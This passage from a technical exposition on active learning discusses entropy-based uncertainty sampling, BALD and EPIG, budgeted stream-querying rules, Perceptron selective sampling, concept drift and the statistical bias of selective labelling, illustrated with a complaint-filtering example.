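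Dropout takes less computation. It switches off a random share of a network's units, normally only during training. If it stays on during prediction, the same input produces a slightly different output each time, and each pass can be treated as a different model. In *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023) ran each input through their networks 100 times. With a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, they counted each tree as one model.

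Neither method draws from the exact posterior, and the choice of method affects how uncertainty is split between the labels and the parameters. Wimmer and colleagues trained classifiers to tell upright rectangles from flat ones, then showed them shapes that were closer and closer to squares. An ensemble attributed most of the uncertainty to the labels. A Laplace approximation, which fits a bell-shaped distribution around one trained network and samples models from it, attributed most of it to the parameters. BALD would therefore have given these shapes a much higher priority for labelling with the Laplace approximation than with the ensemble.

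### A measure based on likelihoods

Nguyen, Destercke and Hüllermeier (2019), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Sampling*, measure epistemic uncertainty without entropy. Their method, for problems with two classes, considers how well each possible model fits the labelled data, relative to the best-fitting one. This gives every model h a plausibility π(h) between 0 and 1. The support for class 1 at a point x is then

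$$\pi(1 \mid x) = \sup_{h} \min\big[\pi(h),\; p_h(1 \mid x) - p_h(0 \mid x)\big]$$

The support for class 1 is high only if some model both fits the data well and gives class 1 a clearly higher probability than class 0. The support for class 0 is defined the same way with the classes swapped. Epistemic uncertainty is the smaller of the two supports, so it is high when one well-fitting model gives class 1 a clearly higher probability and another does the same for class 0. Aleatoric uncertainty is 1 minus the larger support, so it is high when no well-fitting model gives either class a clearly higher probability.

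The simplest application uses only the number of labelled points of each class near x. Equal counts give a prediction of 0.5 and an entropy of 1 bit, however many points there are, but the two supports change with that number. With one neighbour of each class, epistemic uncertainty is 0.62 and aleatoric uncertainty is 0.38. With five of each, they are 0.41 and 0.59, and with fifty of each, 0.18 and 0.82. With no neighbours, every model is fully plausible and the uncertainty is entirely epistemic.

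Nguyen and colleagues compared four ways to choose points on eight small data sets. With decision trees and a classifier based on nearby points, choosing by epistemic uncertainty worked best and choosing by aleatoric uncertainty worked worst, with random selection and ordinary uncertainty sampling in between. Epistemic uncertainty sampling consistently beat ordinary uncertainty sampling, though not by a large margin. With logistic regression, which always draws a straight boundary, the two performed about equally well, probably because a straight line has so few parameters that a handful of labels determines it, leaving little epistemic uncertainty to guide the choice.

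Hoarau, Lemaire and colleagues (2023) point out in *Evidential uncertainty sampling for active learning* that calculating the extra information requires the labelled data as well as the model's predictions. For logistic regression, it also requires solving a series of optimisation problems for each candidate point.

### Does the split measure what its names suggest?

*Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) describes the entropy decomposition as arguably the most common entropy-based way to quantify uncertainty. Researchers disagree about whether the names "aleatoric" and "epistemic" fit its two parts, though nobody disputes the algebra.

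A learner who knows nothing about a coin considers every chance of heads from 0 to 1 equally plausible. Its prediction has an entropy of 1 bit, which the decomposition splits into 0.72 bits of aleatoric uncertainty and 0.28 bits of epistemic uncertainty. Wimmer and colleagues object that a learner who knows nothing should have as much epistemic uncertainty as possible. The decomposition instead gives the maximum of 1 bit to a learner who already knows quite a lot, namely that the coin has either two heads or two tails.

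They also object to adding the two parts. At the start of learning, all the uncertainty should count as epistemic. If total and epistemic uncertainty are both at their maximum on the same scale, the aleatoric part must be zero, even if the labels are noisy. In their experiments with image classifiers, the estimated aleatoric uncertainty usually started high and fell as the training set grew, though the noise in the data had not changed. They conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses, whereas "epistemic uncertainty" should mean ignorance.

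I think this objection is stronger against using entropy to report how much a model doesn't know than against using it to choose which points to label.

If a coin is equally likely to have two heads or two tails, one flip shows which and so gives one bit of information. One flip of a coin whose chance of heads is wholly unknown gives only 0.28 bits, because many values for that chance remain plausible afterwards. The decomposition therefore correctly ranks the first coin above the second when choosing the next label.

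*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* makes a different criticism by treating both parts as estimates of what would happen with endless data and showing that these estimates can be far off. Endless flips will remove the whole bit of uncertainty if the unknown coin turns out to have two heads, but none of it if the coin turns out to be fair. The 0.28 bits is the average over all the coins the learner considers possible, so it may be badly wrong for the actual coin.

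In some of the active-learning experiments that the paper examines, plain entropy better estimated the long-run fall in uncertainty, yet BALD chose better training data. The paper attributes this to BALD's more accurate estimate of how much the next label will reveal about the parameters, since short-run accuracy is more useful to a learner that acquires labels one at a time. The paper describes this explanation as consistent with its simulations and doesn't claim that it always holds.

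Researchers still argue over the names. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) proposes another way to divide up uncertainty, and it cites a paper whose title describes the aleatoric-epistemic dichotomy as "meaningful and indispensable".

### Information about parameters and information about predictions

A company that filters messages wants correct predictions, not knowledge of the parameters for its own sake. A label can reveal a great deal about the parameters without improving any prediction the company needs.

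Bickford Smith and colleagues prove this with an extreme case. A model has to learn an unknown curve, but only the stretch between positions 0 and 1 matters. Under the model's assumptions, the heights of the curve at two distant positions are practically unrelated. The learner measures the curve at M positions spaced M apart (M, 2M, and so on up to M²). Each measurement gives about half a bit of information about the curve, so as M increases, the total grows without limit, while the information about the stretch between 0 and 1 shrinks to zero. BALD would rate this useless set very highly because it doesn't account for which part of the curve matters, and for the same reason it tends to choose outliers from large pools.

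Their alternative is the expected predictive information gain, or EPIG. It measures how much the label y of a candidate point should reveal about the label y* of another point x*, drawn at random from the inputs that the model will have to classify:

$$\text{EPIG}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x_*}\big[H(y_*) - H(y_* \mid y)\big]$$

Half of the plausible models assign point B a probability of 0.9, and the other half assign it 0.1. Suppose the two halves differ in the same way on 1% of the company's future messages and agree on the rest. The label for B then lowers the entropy of each message in that 1% by 0.32 bits, so EPIG is 0.0032 bits. If the two halves differed on 40% of the messages, EPIG would be 0.13 bits. B's BALD score is 0.53 bits in both cases.

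MacKay described a version of EPIG in 1992 under the name "mean marginal information gain", as *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021) notes. EPIG requires a sample of the inputs on which the model will be used. Houlsby and colleagues saw it as an advantage of BALD that it needs no such sample, since one may not know in advance where a model will be used or how its errors will be judged. The pool itself can often provide the sample. EPIG also takes more computation for classifiers, because it must consider every candidate together with many target points.

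Bickford Smith and colleagues tested EPIG on three tabular data sets, where it beat BALD in some cases and matched it in the others. They then tested it on images of handwritten digits. EPIG's lead over BALD was largest when the classifier only had to tell 1s from 7s but the pool contained all ten digits in equal numbers, since most of the pool was irrelevant to the task. EPIG also beat plain entropy on the digits, and it still performed well when the target inputs came from the pool.

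A newer kind of model, the tabular foundation model, makes the calculation simpler. It is a network trained in advance on many artificial tables, and it predicts the labels of new rows from a set of labelled rows without further training. Adding a row with a possible label and predicting again shows what that label would change. *When, Where, How* (Frey, 2026) used this method to compute EPIG on 20 data sets, with at most 100 labels each. After the final label, EPIG had an average Cohen's kappa (a form of accuracy corrected for chance agreement) of 0.578, compared with 0.549 for a method that chose varied points from the more uncertain half of the pool.

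For roughly the first 50 labels, however, that mixed method did better. With so few labels, the model's predictions are too poor to show which further labels would improve them. Part of EPIG's later advantage came from access to the test inputs, which the mixed method didn't have. Frey found that a much simpler rule did about as well as EPIG with an eighth of the computation. The rule is to take the test inputs with the smallest margins and label the pool point nearest to each.

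### A case where the most uncertain point makes the classifier worse

All of these information scores rely on the model's estimates of what the label will be and how it will change the predictions. Evans, Adams and Anagnostopoulos (2014), in *Targeting Optimal Active Learning via Example Quality*, avoided this by using a problem whose true probabilities they knew, so they could calculate exactly how much a label at any point would change the classifier's error rate.

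The problem has two equally common classes. Each point is a single number drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, centred on −1 for class 1 and +1 for class 2. The best boundary is at 0. The classifier estimates each centre by averaging the labelled points of that class, and puts its boundary halfway between the two estimates. It starts with nine labelled points per class, so a new labelled point moves the estimated centre of its class a tenth of the way towards itself.

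Uncertainty sampling always queries at the estimated boundary, because entropy is highest there. Suppose the estimated centres are −0.5 and 1.5, which puts the boundary at 0.5 and the error rate at 18.8%. A label at 0.5 moves the boundary to 0.45 or 0.55, depending on the class, and the expected error rate falls to 18.5%. A point at −3 almost certainly belongs to class 1, so labelling it would pull that centre to −0.75 and the boundary to 0.375, which lowers the error rate to 17.5%. But uncertainty sampling would not query that point, because the model's entropy there is only about 0.01 bits.

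The rule that entropy is a ceiling on the information gain does not apply here, because it assumes that the learner updates by Bayes' theorem and learns only from the label. This classifier also learns from the position of the point, and it treats a point that it chose as if it were a random member of its class. The pull towards −3 helps only because the estimate for class 1 was already too high.

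A query at the boundary can make the boundary less accurate when it is already nearly right. With estimated centres of −0.98 and 1.02, the boundary is at 0.02. The next label moves it to −0.03 or 0.07 with nearly equal probability, and both are further from the true boundary at 0.

Evans and colleagues examined four sets of estimated centres, and entropy did not select the best point in any of them. In one, labelling the point it selected increased the expected error rate, although a better choice would have reduced it. In another, the boundary was already perfect, so any label could only make it worse. In the last, the two estimated centres were the wrong way round. Labelling points far from the middle would have done most to correct this, but entropy selected the worst point available.

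The example is deliberately simple, and a classifier that fits its boundary directly would respond differently to a point at −3. A real learner also can't choose the best point this way, because it doesn't know the true probabilities. Evans and colleagues therefore built algorithms that estimate the fall in error from the labelled data. These algorithms were competitive with the standard methods in a large comparison, but no method was best throughout.

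## Deciding on each point as it arrives

An online learner can't rank a point against those still to come, so it needs a rule for deciding from the point's score whether to select it.

### A fixed threshold

The simplest rule is to query every point whose entropy is above a fixed threshold. With two classes and a threshold of 0.9 bits, the learner queries whenever p lies between about 0.32 and 0.68. The rule needs no memory of earlier points, but it does not account for the label budget. The number of labels it uses depends on how many predictions fall inside that band, and that number changes as the model improves.

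Suppose half of the company's 2,000 daily messages are complaints, the model's probabilities are well calibrated, and the gap between its two raw outputs follows a bell curve within each class. The error rate then determines how many messages are above the threshold:

| Error rate of the model | Messages per day above 0.9 bits |
|---|---|
| 30.9% | 1,011 |
| 15.9% | 373 |
| 2.3% | 42 |
| 0.6% | 11 |

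The employee has time to label 20 messages a day, and no single threshold suits both the weakest and the strongest model. With the weakest model, about half of all messages qualify, so roughly the first 40 of the morning use up the day's labels. The learner then skips the other 1,960, however uncertain the model is about them. With the strongest model, nine labels go unused every day, and if the error rate falls further, the queries almost stop.

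Cacciarelli and Kulahci describe an early remedy by Dasgupta, Kalai and Monteleoni for classifiers with a straight boundary. The learner starts by querying every point within a wide band around the boundary, and keeps halving the width until enough of the queried points turn out to be misclassified. This limits excessive querying early on, but the learner can still stop querying later because the band never widens again.

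### Choosing the best of a window

A learner that can store a window of points and query the few with the highest entropy doesn't need a threshold. The number of queries is then exactly predictable, whatever the entropies are.

If the company ranks a whole day's messages at once, the employee gets the 20 with the highest entropy. If it splits the day into 20 windows of 100 messages and takes the best of each, she gets only about 13 of those 20 on average, because some windows contain several of them and others contain none. But short windows let the model learn from one label before the learner chooses the next point. Querying several points from one window also risks labeling near-duplicates.

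Sometimes the learner can't wait for a window to fill before deciding. Sarkar, Chakrabartty and Bhanja (2025), in *TAPS*, give the example of a self-driving car that needs an expert's answer at once. When very few labels are available, the main problem is whether to query now or wait. *Budgeted Online Active Learning with Expert Advice and Episodic Priors* (2025) studies streams of known length on which the learner may request only two to five labels and can't go back to earlier points. For a single label, the classic solution to the secretary problem is to let the first 37% of the points pass and then take the first one that scores higher than all of them. This finds the best point about 37% of the time.

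Delayed labels cause problems under any of these rules. Cacciarelli and Kulahci warn that if a label takes three days to arrive, the learner may meanwhile request labels for many similar points, because the model is still just as uncertain about them.

### Moving the threshold to meet a budget

Zliobaite, Bifet and colleagues (2014), in *Active learning with drifting streaming data*, let the threshold change over time. Their threshold θ applies to the highest predicted probability, p₁, and the learner queries when p₁ is below θ. With two classes, θ = 0.684 is the same as 0.9 bits of entropy. After each decision, the variable-threshold rule updates θ:

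$$\theta \leftarrow \begin{cases} \theta(1-s) & \text{after a query} \\ \theta(1+s) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here s is a small step, such as 0.01. Each query makes the rule stricter and each skipped point makes it more lenient. If θ is 0.684 and the model has become at least 90% confident about every message, θ passes 0.9 after 28 messages without a query, and the queries can start again. The rule therefore can't stop querying permanently, as a fixed threshold does.

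However, the update doesn't include the budget. Because the steps up and down are almost equal, θ settles where the learner would query just under half of the points. A separate limit keeps labelling within the budget by switching the rule off whenever the recent rate of labelling exceeds it. With a budget of 1%, the learner is therefore much less selective than if it labelled only the most uncertain 1% of messages. It waits a long time for the limit to allow another label, then uses it on one of the first messages from roughly the more uncertain half.

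Unequal steps would bring the query rate down to 1% without a separate limit. For example, θ could rise by 0.01% after each skipped message and fall by 1% after each query. But climbing from 0.684 to 0.9 would take about 2,750 messages instead of 28.

An open-source version of these rules, scikit-activeml's *Source code for skactiveml.stream._uncertainty_zliobaite*, scores points by least confidence, so with more than two classes it can choose different points than an entropy threshold would. Its default budget is 10% of the stream.

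Sarkar and colleagues set the threshold from the entropies seen so far:

$$\tau = \hat\mu + z\hat\sigma$$

The learner keeps a running mean and standard deviation of the entropy and queries any point whose entropy is above τ, which is z standard deviations above the mean. If entropies were normally distributed, z = 1.645 would select the top 5%, which is the budget. When the learner has queried more than 5% of the points so far, z rises to 1.96, which would select the top 2.5%.

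Sarkar and colleagues prove that the query rate converges to the budget if the entropies are independent draws from a single normal distribution. Real entropies can be distributed very differently. If half the messages have an entropy of 1 bit and half have 0.5 bits, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.25, so τ is 1.16 bits. The entropy of a two-class prediction cannot exceed 1 bit, so the learner never queries.

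They tested the rule with CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions. Accuracy averaged 67.4% over ten image collections, compared with 66.9% for the best earlier method, which receives no labels while it runs. Labelling 5% of the images thus added half a percentage point. The entropy rule beat random querying at the same 5% rate on the four collections where they compared the two.

A quantile makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. Huzaifa, Schönherr and Eisenhofer (2026), in *WISE-ATTA*, keep a list of recent scores and query when a new score is in the top fraction of that list. The fraction depends on how far spending has fallen behind:

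$$\tilde r_t = r + \frac{rt - u_t}{H_c}$$

Here r is the target rate, u_t is the number of labels used before step t, and H_c sets how quickly the learner corrects a gap. Suppose the target is 20%, the learner has used 15 labels by step 100, and H_c is 50. The learner is five labels behind, so the fraction rises to 30%. The calculation doesn't require the length of the stream.

Images arrive in batches of 64, and Huzaifa and colleagues' score surprisingly favours batches in which many predictions have *low* entropy. The classifier in this experiment also adapts without labels, by adjusting its parameters to make its own predictions more certain. The researchers reason that it can use a single correction more reliably when it already handles most of the batch well.

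Within a chosen batch, the learner labels the image for which the model's prediction differs most from that of a running average of its recent versions. Choosing the image with the highest entropy gave the worst results of the three methods compared.

On the ImageNet-K image collection, labelling one image in each of a fifth of the batches cut the error rate from 66.8% to 59.1%. This timing beat spreading the labels evenly or at random at every budget tested. The result is weak evidence about the company's filter, because the models tested keep adapting on their own, while the filter changes only when it gets a label.

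### Querying with a probability

A learner can also use entropy to set the odds of a query, as Dagan and Engelson did with the entropy of a committee's votes. A simple version is

$$q(x) = \min\left(1,\; B\,\frac{H(x)}{\bar H}\right)$$

Here B is the share of points the learner is allowed to label, and H̄ is the average entropy of recent points. Suppose B is 1% and H̄ is 0.2 bits. A message with 1 bit of entropy has a 5% chance of being queried, and one with 0.141 bits has a 0.7% chance. The average share of points queried stays at B as the model becomes more confident, because H̄ falls along with the individual entropies.

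The disadvantage is that the learner usually skips even the most uncertain message. However, it sometimes labels messages that a threshold would never select, and it can use the known probability of each query to correct the training objective for the uneven selection.

*Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation* (2026) uses a similar rule for a different task, estimating an average from a few labels and many predictions. It makes the query probability proportional to the model's estimated error. Since that estimate can stay low for a long time and leave the budget unused, the method occasionally switches to a probability based on the budget alone.

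### Selective sampling and its mistake bound

None of the rules so far comes with a guarantee about the resulting classifier's errors. Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and Zaniboni (2006), in *Worst-Case Analysis of Selective Sampling for Linear Classification*, proved such a guarantee for the Perceptron, a simple classifier with a straight boundary.

The Perceptron stores a list of weights w and computes the weighted sum m = w · x of a point's features. It predicts class +1 if m is positive and class −1 if m is negative. The further |m| is from zero, the further the point is from the boundary. The paper calls m the margin, but it is not a difference between probabilities and it has no upper limit. The procedure for each point is:

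1. Compute m and predict the class from its sign.
2. Query the label with probability b/(b + |m|), where b is a positive constant.
3. If the label shows that the prediction was wrong, add yx to the weights, where y is the true class, +1 or −1. Otherwise leave them alone.

With b = 1, the learner always queries a point on the boundary, queries a point with |m| = 1 half the time, and queries a point with |m| = 9 a tenth of the time. Multiplying all the weights by a constant would change these probabilities but not the predictions, so b has to suit the scale of the data.

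The guarantee compares the learner with any fixed classifier u that one might choose in hindsight:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{mistakes}] \le \left(1+\frac{X^2}{2b}\right)\frac{L}{\gamma} + \frac{\lVert u\rVert^2(2b+X^2)^2}{8b\gamma^2}$$

X is the length of the longest input, and γ is the margin by which u's weighted sum should fall on the correct side of zero. L measures how far u falls short of that margin on the points that change the learner's weights. The bound covers all mistakes, including those on points whose labels the learner never queries. It holds for any sequence of points, even one that an opponent designs, as long as the opponent can't foresee the random draw that decides each query.

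If some u reaches γ on every point, L is zero. Setting b to X²/2 then gives at most (‖u‖X/γ)² expected mistakes, which is the classic bound for a Perceptron that sees every label. If the inputs and u have length 1 and γ = 0.1, the bound is 100 mistakes, regardless of the stream's length. Making b ten times larger or smaller raises the bound to about 300.

Skipping labels does not weaken the bound, because the Perceptron learns more from correcting a confident mistake. In the proof, correcting a mistake brings the weights closer to u by an amount that grows with b + |m|, while the chance of a query is proportional to 1/(b + |m|). The two effects cancel, so each mistake contributes the same expected progress whatever the value of |m|.

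The theorem doesn't give the number of labels the learner will request. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues could write the expected number only as the sum of the query probabilities, and they left finding a useful upper limit as an open problem. The best value of b also depends on data the learner hasn't seen yet. They give a version that adjusts b as it runs, but found that it requested more labels than it needed.

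The experiments used 40,000 Reuters news stories and averaged the results over 50 topics. At seven query rates from 29% to 72%, querying by |m| clearly beat querying at random at the same rate, though the gap narrowed as the rate rose. To reach the same target score, the basic method needed about 60% of the labels and the self-adjusting one about 74%. A third method, which also uses correlations between features, needed only about 9%. So the choice of classifier affected the number of labels needed much more than adjusting b did.

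Cacciarelli and Kulahci describe two variants. For spam filtering, Sculley replaced the query probability with $e^{-\gamma|m|}$, where γ is now just a scaling constant. This probability falls much faster as |m| grows. At |m| = 5, with both constants set to 1, the chance of a query is 0.7% instead of 17%. Hao and colleagues reduce |m| by an amount that grows with the model's uncertainty about m, and always query if the result is zero or less. The learner then queries unfamiliar points even when a poorly trained model places them far from the boundary.

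### When the right answer changes

Concept drift is a change over time in the relation between inputs and labels. Suppose nearly every message that mentions a refund has been a complaint. Then the company starts a trade-in scheme in which claiming a refund is a routine step, and most of these messages are now ordinary requests. The model still gives them a 0.99 probability of being complaints, with an entropy of 0.08 bits. A learner that queries only messages with entropy above 0.9 bits never gets the labels that would show the mistake.

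A window doesn't help, because other messages in it have higher entropy. A variable threshold doesn't help either, as long as the model is unsure about enough other messages to keep θ below 0.99. Even a score based on information gain is at most 0.08 bits here, since the gain can't exceed the entropy. Zliobaite and colleagues point out that uncertainty sampling generally concentrates on points near the decision boundary and can miss changes further away.

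Cacciarelli and Kulahci distinguish this from a change in the inputs alone. If the company starts receiving messages in Portuguese, the correct label for each message stays the same, but the unfamiliar words may well raise the model's entropy enough to trigger queries. In *Active Learning with a Drifting Distribution*, Yang let the distribution of incoming examples change and proved limits on the mistakes and label requests of learners that query where plausible classifiers disagree. The mistake bound of Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues also remains valid when the correct labels change, but if no single u fits both the old and the new labels, L keeps growing and the bound becomes too loose to be of much use.

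The usual remedy is to label some points about which the model is confident. In the randomised rule of Zliobaite and colleagues, the learner multiplies θ by a new random number for each point, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 1. If θ is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.2, a message with p₁ = 0.55 qualifies for labelling 86% of the time, and a refund message with p₁ = 0.99 qualifies 2% of the time. With a standard deviation of 1, these rates become 58% and 34%, a much weaker preference for uncertain messages.

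Zliobaite and colleagues' split rule keeps the two purposes apart by using the variable threshold on part of the stream and querying at random on the rest. The randomly chosen labels also help detect drift. They are a fair sample of the stream, so a rise in the model's error rate on them is a sign of drift, whereas labels chosen for uncertainty overrepresent the hard cases. Zliobaite and colleagues report that their strategies reacted well to unexpected changes anywhere in the input space.

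How soon a learner notices a mistake depends on the query rule and on the model's confidence. Suppose 100 of the company's daily messages mention a refund, and two of the employee's 20 daily labels go to randomly chosen messages. A random label then falls on a refund message about once in ten days, however confident the model is. Querying in proportion to entropy selects one about every two and a half days when the model gives its predicted label for these messages a probability of 0.99, but takes more than 17 days when that probability is 0.999. A small share of purely random queries is safer when the model may be very confident and wrong, though most of those labels add little on a stream that never changes.

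Later work tries to detect drift and respond to it. Aguiar and Cano argue that a fixed budget limits the learner when the stream changes, so they monitor for drift and adjust the budget dynamically. *Multiple active learning method based on concept drift detection* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines a drift detector with different sampling rules for different regions of the input space. The method had the best overall rank for cumulative accuracy on eight real and artificial data sets.

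Getting new labels only partly solves the problem, because the model has also learned from the old ones. *QueryMarket* (2026), which weighs the price of each label against the uncertainty it addresses, uses exponential forgetting, which shrinks the weight of each past observation by a constant factor at every step.

### Choosing which points to forget

A learner on an endless stream can't store every point, but it can use entropy to decide which ones to discard. *Dynamic trees for streaming and massive data contexts* (Anagnostopoulos and Gramacy, 2018) does this with a model made of many decision trees. Each tree divides the inputs into rectangular regions and counts the labels in each region. To divide a region further, the tree needs individual stored points, because their positions show where a new split could go.

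The learner keeps a fixed number of points. When a new point arrives, it discards the stored point with the lowest predictive entropy and adds that point's label to a permanent count for its region. This doesn't change the current prediction and only removes a possible position for a later split. Low-entropy points usually lie deep inside a class, where further splits are unlikely to be useful.

It is easier to use entropy to decide which points to discard than to decide which to label. A learner that queries the points with the highest entropy may keep returning to a boundary it has already explored. When discarding the points with the lowest entropy, it only has to avoid losing important ones, and if it does discard one, the count preserves most of the information.

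Anagnostopoulos and Gramacy tested the method on 4,601 emails, some of them spam, storing only a tenth of the training data at any time. Discarding by entropy gave better predictions than discarding at random, and both beat training on only a tenth of the data. The entropy version predicted almost as well as the model that kept all the data, and in 7% of the runs it made the fewest errors of the four models.

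Drift also causes problems for this method, because the current model may fit an outdated point poorly, leading the learner to treat it as informative and keep it. For changing streams, Anagnostopoulos and Gramacy therefore discard the oldest points and multiply the weight of the permanent counts by a factor λ below 1 each time they add to them. In their simulations of a changing numerical relationship, λ = 0.8 worked best when the change was fast and 0.97 when it was ten times slower. These values limit the counts to the weight of about 5 and 33 points, respectively, however long the stream runs.

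## How entropy-based querying changes what the model learns

A learner that queries by entropy picks messages that are harder to classify than average. Suppose the company's filter misclassifies 2.3% of all messages, and the day's 20 queries all have predicted probabilities near 0.5. If those probabilities are well calibrated, the filter is wrong on about ten of the 20. Anyone who treated the queries as a representative sample would estimate the filter's error rate at about 50%.

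Training looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss on the labelled points, because the average loss over all points is unknown. The average over labelled points is an unbiased estimate of the average over all points when the labelled points are selected at random, but not when they are selected by entropy. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, checked 15 highly cited papers that used active learning to train neural networks on images. Only two mentioned this bias, and neither corrected it.

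### The loss that selective training minimises

Many models learn by gradient descent. The gradient of the loss points in the direction in parameter space in which the loss rises fastest, and its size is how steeply the loss rises. After receiving each label, the learner moves the parameters θ a small step η in the opposite direction.

Now let the learner query each arriving point with probability U. If it queries, it takes the usual step, and otherwise it leaves θ alone. The average change for a point x with label y is therefore

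$$\mathbb{E}[\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t] = -\eta\, U(\theta_t;x)\,\nabla\ell(\theta_t;x,y)$$

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the ordinary loss ℓ. Liu and Li (2023), in *Understanding Uncertainty Sampling via Equivalent Loss*, ask which loss would produce this average step if the learner labelled everything. They call it the equivalent loss, and define it by

$$\nabla\tilde\ell = U\,\nabla\ell$$

So a learner that queries by uncertainty behaves, on average, like one that sees every label but minimises a different loss.

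Take two classes and the log loss. Let q be the model's probability that a certain kind of message is a complaint, and p the true share of complaints among such messages. The average log loss is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Differentiating with respect to q and multiplying by U gives the slope of the average equivalent loss:

$$U(q)\,\frac{q-p}{q(1-q)}$$

When U is entropy, the first factor is positive for every q strictly between 0 and 1. The slope is therefore negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it, as in ordinary training, so the best prediction for this kind of message is still q = p.

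A model with few parameters can't set q separately for each kind of message, though, so the choice of U matters. For example, a filter might have a single weight w and set the log-odds of a complaint to w times the number of exclamation marks. Half the messages have one exclamation mark and half have three, and 90% of each group are complaints. Matching that rate would take w = 2.20 for the first group and w = 0.73 for the second.

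Ordinary training produces w = 1.02, a compromise that gives the two groups complaint probabilities of 0.73 and 0.96. Querying in proportion to entropy produces w = 2.07 and probabilities of 0.89 and 0.998. As the predicted probability for messages with three exclamation marks approaches 1, the filter seldom queries them, so they lose most of their influence on w. The filter still labels every message a complaint, but its average log loss over all messages rises from 0.55 to 0.68 bits. A model with a separate parameter for each group would reach 0.9 for both groups under either method.

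With three or more classes, there may be no equivalent loss. Liu and Li show that one exists only if U stays constant whenever the parameters change smoothly without changing the loss on the point. Entropy doesn't meet this condition. If the true label is "complaint", the first class, the predictions (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) have the same log loss, but their entropies are 1.50 and 1.36 bits. The average step is still entropy times the gradient, but it isn't a gradient descent step on any fixed loss.

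### Confident mistakes

In logistic regression, the model computes a score, which is a weighted sum of the features, and converts it into a probability. For a message that really is a complaint, the gradient of the log loss with respect to the score has size 1 − q. With entropy in bits as the query probability, the average push on the score is the product of the two:

| Predicted probability of the true label | Gradient size | Query probability | Average push |
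|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Under ordinary training, the complaint scored at 0.01 affects the model about twice as strongly as the one scored at 0.5. Under entropy querying, its average effect is about a sixth as strong, because the learner queries its label only 8% of the time. The average effect is greatest for scores near 0.3 and shrinks as the score falls further, so worse mistakes take longer to correct.

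The fading also changes the shape of the loss. Log loss in logistic regression is convex, meaning that its curve along any straight line through parameter space never bends downwards. Any minimum of a convex loss is the lowest point overall, so the starting point shouldn't affect where training ends. If the push weakens as a prediction gets worse, the curve flattens on that side, and the equivalent loss isn't convex. Liu and Li find this for both entropy and least confidence. Log loss has no upper limit, but the equivalent loss for entropy never exceeds π²/6, about 1.64, if entropy and log loss both use natural logarithms.

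Liu and Li's main guarantee compares uncertainty sampling with labelling every point when both use the same expected number of labels. It bounds how far each learner's error rate can exceed the lowest possible. If the uncertainty-sampling learner always queries at the boundary and queries 10% of points on average, using a step size that doesn't require knowing that average in advance, the leading term of its bound is 42% of the bound for labelling everything.

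The result requires a convex equivalent loss, bounded gradients, a bounded distance from the starting parameters to the best ones, and a query probability that varies smoothly and peaks at the boundary. It also requires zero approximation error, meaning that the model can do as well on the loss as any function could. The exclamation-mark filter fails this last requirement. Entropy with logistic regression fails the convexity requirement however good the features are, so the guarantee doesn't cover it, though it may still save labels.

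Some other pairs of loss function and query probability do give a convex equivalent loss. One pair is the squared hinge loss, which penalises scores that are wrong or only slightly right, and the query probability 1/(1 + μ|s|), where s is the score and μ is at most 1. Liu and Li prove that with the ordinary hinge loss, no query probability that falls with distance from the boundary keeps the equivalent loss convex.

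### Following the error rate downhill

In *Uncertainty Sampling is Preconditioned Stochastic Gradient Descent on Zero-One Loss*, Mussmann and Liang (2018) proved that a learner querying only points in a narrow band around its decision boundary optimizes something close to the error rate itself.

Inside the band, every prediction is close to 0.5, so every labelled point pushes the boundary with a weight of about 0.5. Suppose the band holds 60 complaints and 40 other messages. The complaints push the boundary one way and the other messages push it back, so the net push is proportional to the difference, 20. If the boundary moves so that the filter classifies the whole band as complaints rather than as other messages, it gains 60 correct answers and loses 40, a net gain of 20. The average push is therefore proportional to the slope of the error rate.

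The error rate that the learner descends is a smoothed one:

$$Z_r(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[Q(-y\,s/r)\big]$$

Here y is the label, +1 or −1, s is the score and r sets the width of the band. Q rises gradually from 0 to 1 as a point moves from the correct side of the boundary to the wrong side. As r shrinks, Q becomes a sudden jump and Z_r becomes the ordinary error rate. Mussmann and Liang prove that each update lowers Z_r on average unless the learner is already near a flat spot, and that the learner converges to a flat spot. The proof requires strong regularisation, a penalty on large weights that keeps each update small, and a loss that is exactly linear near the boundary. Log loss is slightly curved there, which adds an error that shrinks with the band.

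Minimising the error rate can work better than minimising log loss, since the parameters with the lowest log loss don't always give the fewest errors. But the error rate can have several local minima, and which one the learner reaches depends on where it starts.

Mussmann and Liang demonstrate both effects with four round clusters of points in a plane. The left and right clusters are positive and hold 20% and 30% of the points. The bottom and top clusters are negative and hold 40% and 10%. No straight line separates the classes. The four best lines each misclassify one whole cluster, with error rates of about 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%.

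Logistic regression trained on randomly chosen points ended with an error rate of about 20%. Uncertainty sampling, started from one labelled point per class, ended at one of four error rates, depending on the two starting points. Some runs did better than training on unlimited random data, while others had twice its error rate.

A learner on the worst line cannot discover its mistake, because it queries only near the line. The misclassified cluster holds 40% of the data, but in the version of the example that Liu and Li reran, its centre is about six standard deviations from the line, so the learner almost never requests a label for a point in that cluster. Schütze and colleagues described this in 2006 as the missed cluster effect. The company's misclassified refund messages are a missed cluster that drift created.

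Mussmann and Liang then ran logistic regression on 22 real data sets, each with 7,000 training points. On each data set, they did ten runs at each of 13 starting sizes, from 2 to 7,000 randomly chosen labeled points, for 2,860 runs in all. They recorded the error rate at which uncertainty sampling settled, not how quickly it got there. In some runs, this error was lower than that of a classifier trained on all the points. But on most data sets, the average error was higher than the classifier's for most starting sizes. Both the average error and the spread between runs fell as the number of starting labels grew.

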